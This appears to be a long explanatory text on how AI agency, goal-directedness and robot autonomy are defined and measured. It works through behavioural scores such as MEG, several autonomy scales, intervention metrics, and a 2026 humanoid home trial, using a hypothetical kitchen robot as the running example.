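Some probes are also too dangerous to run. To find out whether a robot carrying a hot pan will abandon its plan when a child steps into its path, an engineer has to read the stopping rule and test it with an empty pan and a dummy. A manufacturer that promises how its robot will behave in every home also can't rely on trials in a few of them.

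A log entry can also mislead, because the robot may record a preference or a plan and then act on something else. Editing the entry is a better test than reading it. If an engineer changes the cupboard estimate from 0.62 to 0.40 and the next mug goes on the rack, the robot was using that number. If the mug still goes in the cupboard, something else determines where it puts mugs, or the grasping skill is repeating a movement from its training.

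An engineer can also run such tests on a copy of the software in a simulated kitchen, where two weeks of changed habits may take only minutes and no real household is affected. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated family is, and it has to react to what the robot does, as the simulated users did in Patel and Chernova's tests.

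## Measures of agency computed from behaviour

We can know which mechanism drives the kitchen robot without knowing how much of an agent it is. If agency is the degree to which behaviour is well explained as the pursuit of a goal, then to measure it we need a way to score explanations and a rival explanation to compare with. Most attempts start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several "stances" for predicting what a system will do. Under the physical stance, we predict from physics and what the system is made of. Under the design stance, we predict from what it was designed to do. Under the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett holds that we are justified in saying that a system wants something if saying so helps us predict its behaviour.

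Dennett's simplest example of an artefact that supports the intentional stance is the thermostat, the borderline case from the previous section. Orseau and colleagues compare it with two clearer cases. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The intentional description is more useful for the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

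### Device or agent

Orseau and colleagues calculate whether a system is better described by a rule from inputs to outputs, in which case they call it a device, or by a goal, in which case they call it an agent. They test this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer sees only the triangle's path.

The device explanation covers every rule that chooses the next move from the last move and the type of cell ahead. There are 24 such contexts and four possible moves, which gives about 280 trillion fixed rules. A short formula averages over them, with some allowance for randomness. The first time the triangle meets a context, each move has probability 1/4. If it has met the context *n* times and always made the same move, that move now has probability

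$$\frac{n+1}{n+4},$$

which is 2/5 after one visit and 11/14 after ten. The device explanation therefore does well when the triangle keeps doing the same thing in the same context.

The agent explanation covers four goals, one for each balloon. For every square, the software works out which moves are best for reaching each balloon. A goal-seeker makes one of the best moves towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over the four goals and all values of ε, so the observer doesn't have to guess how often the triangle fails to make one of the best moves.

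Each explanation now gives a probability for the whole path. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{agent})}{\Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{agent}) + \Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{device})}.$$

The probabilities are tiny, so the results below are given as losses, *L* = −ln Pr(path), where lower is better. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the losses differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds in favour of "agent" are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1.

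| Path | Loss as device | Loss as agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| along the walls, turning at each corner | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| to a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

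The clumsy path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. It is longer and leads to a balloon that is hard to reach, so even a meandering route there is unlikely without a goal.

The random path shows a weakness of the method. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would produce a loss of 100 ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is lower than the loss of either explanation. Odds of 12 to 1 for "device" only mean that the device explanation did slightly less badly. The result for the wall-follower also depends on which goals were available. An observer might say that it wants to avoid walls, but the agent explanation included only balloons as goals.

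In another path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. The device explanation has a loss of 64.49. An agent with a single fixed goal has a loss of 92.14, because the path is a poor route to any one balloon. The odds therefore favour "device" by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Its loss falls to 30.30, and the odds now favour "agent" by about 700 trillion to one.

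Both calculations use the same path. A kitchen robot that stops loading plates to deal with spilled milk could likewise get either verdict, depending on whether the observer allowed for a change of goal.

### If its actions had different effects

A score based only on what a system does can also make luck look like purpose. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would not change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that a system with very few possible behaviours already has a short description, so a description in terms of goals can't be much shorter.

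On their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the ice under the mouse lets it go the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise sends it the opposite way. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

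and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse goes the way it chose only 25% of the time, the two numbers swap. A mouse that learns about the new ice and starts choosing left is an agent by this definition.

The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it, for example over many repeated trials. "Policy" therefore means the rule the mouse uses within one trial, which can change as a result of earlier trials. This is narrower than the sense used so far, in which a policy maps the whole history to the next action, so that even a mouse that learns has one fixed policy.

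Suppose an update to the dishwasher swaps its "start" and "cancel" commands. The timetable robot keeps sending the old command, because its program has no way to record the change. It is not an agent by this definition. But the robot and its programmer together do adapt, since a programmer who heard about the swap would rewrite the routine. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat in the same way. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would not change its behaviour, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different one.

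A trained neural network with fixed weights will usually fail as well. It may cope with a plate in an unusual place, because its policy already covers that, but it will keep sending the wrong command. Retraining it with the swapped commands would produce a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting fixed policy. A network trained on many dishwashers with different commands could be an exception, because it might have learned to try another command when the first one fails, and could then adapt without changing its weights.

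A robot is an agent in this sense if it corrects its description of "start" from what it observes, or if somebody tells it about the swap and its search then finds a different plan. Replanning alone is not enough. A robot may make a new plan whenever a plate slips, but if its description of "start" is wrong, every new plan will contain the same mistake.

Whether to include training depends on what we want to know. The frozen policy is enough to predict what the robot will do tonight. But if a manufacturer retrains its robots every month on owners' ratings, the system as a whole adapts to whatever raises those ratings, even if no single robot adapts during an evening. We have to include the training to find out what that system is steering towards.

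The same approach can separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and objectives, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The procedure also wrongly labels a person and a household robot as a single agent if they share one objective, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

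### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no answer with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given objective than by guessing at random.

Let *U* be a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. The prediction comes from a family of model policies π<sub>β</sub>, which for a single decision have the form

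$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}.$$

With β = 0, the model acts at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Each of these models is the most random policy that achieves its level of expected utility, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. If the system has *k* actions to choose from at each step, then

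$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k} \right) \right].$$

Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes to that side 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also does so 80% of the time, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a system a negative score if that seems more natural.

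Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any objective it can't affect. The score adds up over decisions, so a longer task can provide more evidence that a system has a goal.

The difference between two of the kitchen robots' MEG scores depends on how often the kitchen is dirty. Let the utility be +1 when the robot clears a dirty kitchen or leaves a clean one alone, and −1 otherwise. If the kitchen is dirty on half of all evenings, the checklist robot is always right and scores 0.69 per evening. The timetable robot clears every time, is right half the time, and scores 0. If the kitchen is dirty on 90% of evenings, the timetable robot's score rises to 0.37. If it is dirty every evening, both robots score 0.69, or 9.7 over 14 evenings. MEG measures behaviour only in the situations that come up, so it can't separate the robots in this last case unless the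 evenings include some probes.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | MEG for the stated objective | Highest MEG found for any objective |
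|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score does rise slightly again at four squares. The scores in the right-hand column come from using a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the policy. They stay high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, which looks like the pursuit of a narrower goal. The search can miss the best utility function, so these scores are lower bounds. In the first row, it found no utility function that explained the policy as well as the stated objective did.

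Scores fell as the researchers made policies more random. With a tenth of the moves random, MEG for the stated objective was only 2.4, although the best objective that the network found still scored 26.1. This happens because the measure chooses β so that the best-fitting model earns the same average reward as the system. A few random steps beside a cliff greatly reduce the reward, so the matching model chooses its moves almost at random. A household robot that pursued its goal well but occasionally broke a glass could get a misleadingly low score in the same way, if the utility function penalized broken glass heavily.

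The score also depends on which variables the observer includes. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards producing exactly the actions it produces, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. If the observer leaves out the variable a robot actually pursues, the score may be too low. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that partly addresses this second problem. Suppose the robot's actions affect the owners' happiness at breakfast only through the state of the kitchen at midnight. Then the robot is at least as goal-directed towards some state of the kitchen as it is towards happy owners, so the observer can measure the kitchen at midnight instead of the owners' happiness at breakfast.

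*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects to the definition in *Discovering Agents*. That method requires somebody to mark certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and it can find an agent in one diagram of a situation but not in another. MEG avoids this and is easier to compute. The paper concedes that the older method deals better with changed circumstances, and suggests computing MEG under interventions as future work. Both methods require experiments. MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which would be difficult in a real kitchen, and it may take too much computation for complex systems.

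### Tests on language-model agents

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. They define

$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>c</sub> is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully.

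In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% each time. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. The researchers test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

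Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Much more capable agents have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method would also work for a robot. One could test how well it detects dirt when that is its only task, then check whether it looks as carefully while clearing a whole kitchen.

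In another task, the tower falls down and the researchers check whether the model starts again. Persistence suggests a goal, but a language model can also get stuck repeating the same output. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem for a test that counts how many measurements a model takes. The digger wasp poses a similar problem.

More recent work combines behavioural scores with evidence from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* begins with ordinary capability tests, then changes the agent's environment and gives it tasks with several goals to check whether its behaviour still fits the goal. The other half of the evaluation uses the decoders described in the section on planning to examine the model's internal representations.

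### Behaviour or internal structure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor internal structure can give an objective measure of goal-directedness.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures are puzzles about extreme cases. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so every mouse might seem to be seeking it. MEG gives a score of zero here because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, but this only means that nothing the mouse does in this maze is evidence of whether it is seeking cheese.

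Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the kitchen robot's goal could be an empty sink, an empty sink by 21:00, or no complaints at breakfast. Further probes can distinguish any two of these goals, but someone can always propose another. An observer can still make useful predictions without settling every case. If the owners are always home in the evening, it may not matter whether the robot would also clear the sink in an empty house.

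Measures of agency computed from behaviour usually treat one system as the only decision-maker, but in a home several parties respond to each other. An owner may leave the plates because the robot will load them, and the robot may wait because the owner often loads them. Models with several decision-makers exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

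Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures on the grounds that very different internal structures can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence that raw weights are hard to interpret, but much weaker evidence that a network's activity is hard to interpret while it runs. In the Sokoban experiments described earlier, researchers decoded plans from a network's activity and changed its behaviour by editing those plans, so at least some networks store their plans in a form that researchers can find.

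A goal may also depend partly on the system's environment. A mouse that looks for something yellow finds cheese as long as cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, and its internal state might contain nothing about cheese. Adding a yellow sponge would show whether the mouse is looking for cheese or for anything yellow, so in this case a behavioural experiment helps to interpret the internal state.

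Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can be useful tools if people state the assumptions behind them, and they recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's internal algorithm could eventually work better than a behavioural score, because it might show which variables the network pursues and would be less sensitive to changed circumstances. They measured behaviour mainly because that was more practical in 2024.

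### One score or a profile

Even an accurate measure of goal-directedness would leave out things that people associate with agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing each system by its position on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Minimal form | Fuller form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeks or maintains some state despite disturbances | chooses actions by working out the value of their outcomes |
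| Autonomy, in Dung's sense | starts acting by itself | relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in |
| Efficacy | affects a virtual world, or a physical one with a person supervising and assisting | affects the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | has learned that some actions pay off only later | makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | has beliefs and acts on them | can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

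Dung's "efficacy" is closer than Dung's "autonomy" to the main sense of autonomy in robotics.

On this view, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. A chatbot that plans well but can only produce text therefore can't be ranked overall against a robot vacuum that plans badly but moves around the house. Dung also argues that a system without any goal-directedness has none of the other four dimensions either. The timetable robot would then probably not be an agent at all, because it doesn't seek or maintain any state of the kitchen, even though it did its work without help on all 14 evenings.

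Ferreira sets a stricter minimum, requiring an agent to have perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters in the present situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that revises the other four. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency comes in degrees. A thermostat has a sensor, a target and feedback, but it doesn't weigh anything, so it would not qualify. It would probably count as minimally goal-directed under Dung's account, as bacteria do, because it brings the room back to the set temperature after somebody opens a window.

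Dung and Ferreira disagree partly because they have different purposes. Dung wants to compare animals, people and machines, so a definition that excluded most of them would be of little use. Ferreira wants to specify what an always-present assistant should have, and such an assistant can be useless or dangerous if it lacks a constraint or fails to judge what matters. Ferreira also rejects the idea that a model, memory, tools and planning are enough to make an agent, since a system could have them all and still fail to act when it should. The five elements are meant to describe how such parts have to be organized.

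A single number is useful for purposes such as tracking one model through training or comparing two versions of a robot on the same task. But a buyer who saw only a goal-directedness score would not know whether the robot learns or how far ahead it plans. Dung's profile gives more of this information but has no common scale for its dimensions, so two people could agree on all the evidence about a robot and still disagree about whether its planning was moderate or high.

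### The observer's frame

The goal-switching triangle got opposite verdicts because the observer changed the list of explanations. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on the observer in a similar way. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

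An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a person holds a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system counts as the source of its actions can also depend on how we describe it. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another. Goals are hard to identify because any behaviour fits some objective. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To rule out such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Adaptation also depends on the definition used. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only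 a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that agency has no frame-independent measure, and leave a formal proof to later work. Dung, like other followers of Dennett, ties goals to the intentional stance but denies that they exist only relative to an interpreter. On Dung's view, a system's goals are objective patterns in its behaviour that an observer can notice by taking the intentional stance.

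The two positions differ less than they seem to. Once the frame is fixed, the result does not depend on the observer. Anyone who uses the same rules, the same four balloons and the same path will get losses of 18.01 and 37.48 for the circling triangle. Prior opinion also has limited influence. An observer would still believe that this triangle was seeking a balloon only if their prior odds in favour of it were more than 290 million to one.

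The choice of hypotheses matters far more than the prior probability of agency. Letting the agent change goals made the other path about 7 × 10^26 times as probable under the agent explanation, and no reasonable difference in prior opinion is that large. An observer should therefore put more effort into listing plausible goals than into estimating how likely agency is to begin with.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but leave open how to choose a good one, suggesting predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. By that criterion, some frames are clearly better than others. For example, a list of goals that never change can be rejected because it predicts the switching triangle badly. Choosing the boundary is harder, because two boundaries can both give good predictions but suit different questions. If the kitchen robot gets stuck and a company expert guides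 it by remote control, an observer could draw the boundary around the robot alone or around both the robot and the expert. The robot and expert together may pursue a clean kitchen far more reliably than the robot alone, and an owner who sees only the clean kitchen might credit the robot alone with that reliability.

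## Autonomy and how much of the work people still do

When a company expert guides the kitchen robot by remote control, the counters may end up spotless, but a person has done much of the work, so the robot is not autonomous in the main robotics sense. Computer scientists and lawyers also use "autonomous" in senses that have little to do with how much help the robot gets, so a robot can be autonomous in one sense but not in another.

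### Different things people mean by autonomy

The robotics vocabulary standard, ISO 8373, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. This is close to the main sense, though it also requires sensing. Gammelli and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an autonomous robot perceives its surroundings and acts in pursuit of its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. They treat autonomy as one part of automation, the wider practice of reducing human involvement in tasks, and distinguish it by its emphasis on active decision-making. They class a welding robot as automated but not autonomous, even if it adjusts its motors by feedback all day, because engineers arranged the factory around it and worked out in advance how it should handle variations.

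In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig instead treat an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned. Baker and colleagues similarly describe a sliding scale from dependence on a machine's design and prior knowledge to independence from them.

Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later. The last condition rules out a payroll program, whose output normally has no effect on its later input. The agenda can be one that a designer built in, since Franklin and Graesser accept that even a thermostat meets the definition.

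Ferreira calls an agent autonomous only if it acts under nobody's mandate. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous in this sense, while one that writes code for a developer is delegated, however little help it needs. Where the agent's goals came from doesn't matter. A robot that served a family for ten years without help would still be delegated, and it would become autonomous only if the family gave up its authority over what the robot does.

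The EU AI Act uses autonomy to help define which systems it covers. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a robot that stops learning once it leaves the factory can still be an AI system. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a buyer can't infer how often a robot will need human help from the fact that the Act covers it.

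A cheap vacuum cleaner can serve as an example for these senses. It starts at 10:00 every weekday, drives in straight lines, turns when its bumper touches something, and returns to its dock after 45 minutes. It keeps no map and learns nothing. For a month it finishes every run, and nobody touches it except to empty the bin.

| Sense | Is the vacuum autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 8373 | yes, for this floor | it steers by its bumper and nobody helps |
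| Gammelli and colleagues | hardly | its designers fixed its response to every bump in advance |
| Russell and Norvig | no | a year of collisions would not change what it does |
| Franklin and Graesser | yes, on their broad reading | it senses and moves, which changes what it senses next, and it has a built-in agenda |
| Ferreira | no | it falls below the minimum for being an agent at all |
| EU AI Act | to some degree, but it is probably not an AI system | it runs unaided, but people wrote all its rules |

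One robot can also be more autonomous than another by one definition and less autonomous by the other. Suppose a newer vacuum learns over several weeks which rooms get dirtiest, but gets stuck under the sofa every day until somebody pulls it out. It is more autonomous than the old vacuum in Russell and Norvig's sense and less autonomous in that of ISO 8373. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as "our most autonomous vacuum yet", even though its owners would have to help it more often.

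### What autonomy scales grade

Most researchers treat autonomy as a matter of degree and have proposed scales for it. The scales differ in what increases from one level to the next.

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a widely used scale of robot autonomy in 2014, with ten levels from manual operation to full autonomy. Yang, Patel and colleagues explain in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) that each level corresponds to the robot's abilities to sense, plan and act. At a fairly low level called batch processing, a person makes the plan and the robot carries it out, which roughly describes a vacuum that runs on a timer.

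Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to grade how far a machine can make decisions independently of a human teammate. A vacuum has "occasional autonomy" if it maps and cleans a room but needs a person's help with new obstacles or to resume after a pause. At the next level, "limited autonomy", the machine decides when to hand control back to a person. A robot that stops and reports that it can't reach the sink therefore ranks above one that pushes against a chair until somebody notices, though each needs help once.

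In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They developed the scale for software agents, but it can also describe a kitchen robot. An operator steers the robot's arm, and a collaborator does some of the dishes. A consultant answers the robot's questions about the frying pan, and an approver confirms before the robot throws anything away. An observer watches and can stop the robot. Feng et al. also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. For example, a company could sell a robot that can clear the whole kitchen alone but still asks before starting the dishwasher.

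*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes four levels of responsibility that people can hand over to a robot. At the lowest level, the robot executes a single primitive action, such as picking up a mug. At the second, it completes a task, such as loading the dishwasher. At the third, it coordinates a workflow of several tasks, such as clearing the kitchen after dinner. At the highest level, it fulfils a standing role, such as looking after the kitchen from day to day.

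For software agents, Mitchell and colleagues grade how much of a program's flow a model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model selects between two branches, selects which tool to call, or determines whether the program continues. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. Some robots come close to this level because their foundation model writes short programs that move the arm through several actions before the model determines what to do next. The scale doesn't measure supervision, so a robot's grade would be the same even if a person were watching every movement with a hand on the stop button.

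The differences are clearest in an awkward case, such as a robot that has looked after a family's kitchen for a month while a remote expert steered its every movement.

| Scale | What it grades | Where this robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues | who senses, plans and acts | near the bottom, since a person plans everything |
| Mirsky | decisions made independently of a human teammate | at the bottom |
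| Feng and colleagues | the user's role | at the top for the family, who only watch; at the bottom for the expert, who operates it |
| *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* | responsibility handed over | at the top for robot and expert together; not on the ladder for the robot alone |
| Mitchell and colleagues | control of the program's flow | at the bottom |

The disagreement in the third row matters for real products, because the person who helps a home robot often works for the company, not the household. Yang and colleagues described four versions of one robot to 21 participants, who rated on a five-point scale how much control they would feel they had over each. Two versions acted by themselves, one as the manufacturer had programmed it and the other after learning from the user's demonstrations. The other two had no autonomy and were steered remotely, one by the user and the other by a hired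 professional.

Compared with the robot that users steered themselves, the statistical model estimates a rating 0.87 points lower for the robot they had taught and 2.00 points lower for the one the professional steered. For the fully autonomous robot, the two effects and their interaction add up to

$$-0.865 - 1.996 + 0.980 = -1.881.$$

People felt about equally little control over a robot with no autonomy and a robot with full autonomy, because in both cases someone or something else decided what it did. Participants wanted more control when the stakes were higher, for example when the robot had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies. The study was small, all the participants were under 35, and they were imagining robots they had seen in a 90-second video. The findings are still a reason to report who helps a robot as well as how much they help.

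### Counting the help

A level such as "limited autonomy" doesn't tell an owner how many times the robot will need help this week. For that, somebody has to count. Suppose a robot works for *t* hours, during which people intervene *n* times and steer it remotely for *t*<sub>r</sub> hours. It attempts *N* chores and completes *N*<sub>0</sub> of them with no intervention. Three useful measures are then

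$$\text{interventions per hour} = \frac{n}{t}, \qquad \text{remote share} = \frac{t_r}{t}, \qquad \text{completion without help} = \frac{N_0}{N}.$$

The fourth thing to report is the range of chores and homes behind these numbers, because without it the other three can mislead.

If a robot vacuum needs one intervention in 10 hours and a humanoid needs 12 in 6 hours of mixed chores, their rates are 0.1 and 2 per hour, so the humanoid seems to need 20 times as much help. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.003 to 0.56 per hour for the vacuum and about 1.0 to 3.5 for the humanoid.

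The choice of chores could explain the whole gap, though. Suppose the humanoid's log looks like this:

| Chore | Hours | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 2 | 0 |
| Dishes | 2 | 7 |
| Laundry | 2 | 5 |

On vacuuming, the only chore both robots did, the humanoid has the better record. This is very weak evidence that it vacuums more reliably, since a robot that needed help once every 10 hours would still get through two hours without help about 82% of the time. But the overall rates are no evidence that it vacuums worse. The vacuum can't load a dishwasher, and a rate per hour of vacuuming doesn't show that. A rate of "0.1 interventions per hour" is meaningful only if its scope is stated, such as "while vacuuming one flat, after the owners had picked everything up off the floor".

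The other measures can also change the ranking. If the vacuum's single intervention was a remote operator steering it for 40 minutes, its remote share is 6.7%. If each of the humanoid's 12 interventions was a 20-second correction by remote control, its share is 1.1%. Suppose the humanoid finished 30 chores in its six hours. If the 12 interventions were on 12 different chores, it completed 60% of the chores without help. If they were all on three difficult chores, it completed 90% without help, and an owner could do those three by hand.

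A robot can lower its intervention rate per hour just by working more slowly. If the humanoid took 12 hours to do the same 30 chores and still needed 12 interventions, its rate would fall from two per hour to one, with no benefit to the household. Counting interventions per chore avoids this problem.

Questions are harder to classify. An owner who answers a robot's question by telling it to leave the pan to soak hasn't taken over, corrected or rescued it, so the answer isn't an intervention under the definition used here. But a robot that asks 40 questions an evening is hardly doing the work alone. Questions should probably be counted separately. Mirsky notes that it can be better for a service robot to interrupt its owner than to carry out the wrong task, and a score that treated every question as a failure would reward robots for guessing.

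None of these measures counts the time people spend watching. Suppose an owner needs 25 minutes to clear the kitchen by hand. The robot needs an hour, after the owner has spent five minutes putting away the sharp knives. A technician watches the whole time and never touches the controls. The robot has no interventions, a remote share of zero and a perfect record of completion without help, but the job has taken 65 minutes of human time instead of 25. If *m* is the number of robots one technician watches at once, the human time in minutes is

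$$H = 5 + \frac{60}{m}.$$

With two robots per technician, the job takes 35 minutes of human time, still more than doing it by hand. With four it takes 20 minutes, and with six it takes 15. A company that wants to show that its robots save labour therefore has to publish *m*, the number of robots per technician, along with any time people spend on repairs or on cleaning up after mistakes.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

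The best recent evidence on whether robots can complete tasks without help is the Figure test from the first section, which counted any run with a safety intervention as a failure. In September 2026, Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". According to Market Business News, Figure had already trained the robots for each chore elsewhere, but did no training or fine-tuning in the 30 homes.

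The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure fixed beforehand and which allowed no partial credit. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, within a minute per toy. A towel counted as folded if its four corners came within an inch of meeting, and the robot had three minutes per towel. On the bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, and the fabric had to be smooth.

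Under these rules the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested an identical model that had the same training on the three chores but had not first learned from Index, the company's large collection of videos that people record of their everyday activities with a phone app and wearable cameras. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. (Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%.) Since everything else was the same, this is strong evidence that the human data made the difference. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the improvement did not come from a collection devoted mainly to those chores.

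If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 61%. They probably weren't, because trials in the same home share its lighting, furniture and bed height. The uncertainty for a home outside the 30 tested should therefore be wider than this interval, especially in a place unlike the Bay Area.

The whole-task rule makes the score look worse than the robot's individual movements. Suppose the living-room chore also succeeded 56% of the time, that there were 14 toys, and that the robot's chance with each was the same and independent of the others. Then it must have dealt with each toy correctly about 96% of the time, because

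$$0.56^{1/14} \approx 0.96.$$

An owner who doesn't mind picking up one last toy would be happier with this robot than the score suggests, but one who wants to stop thinking about the chore would not. The imaginary kitchen robot finished its work without help on 14 evenings in a row. A robot with a 56% chance of finishing without help each evening would manage that about once in 3,000 attempts. To have an even chance of managing it, a robot would need a success rate of about 95% each evening.

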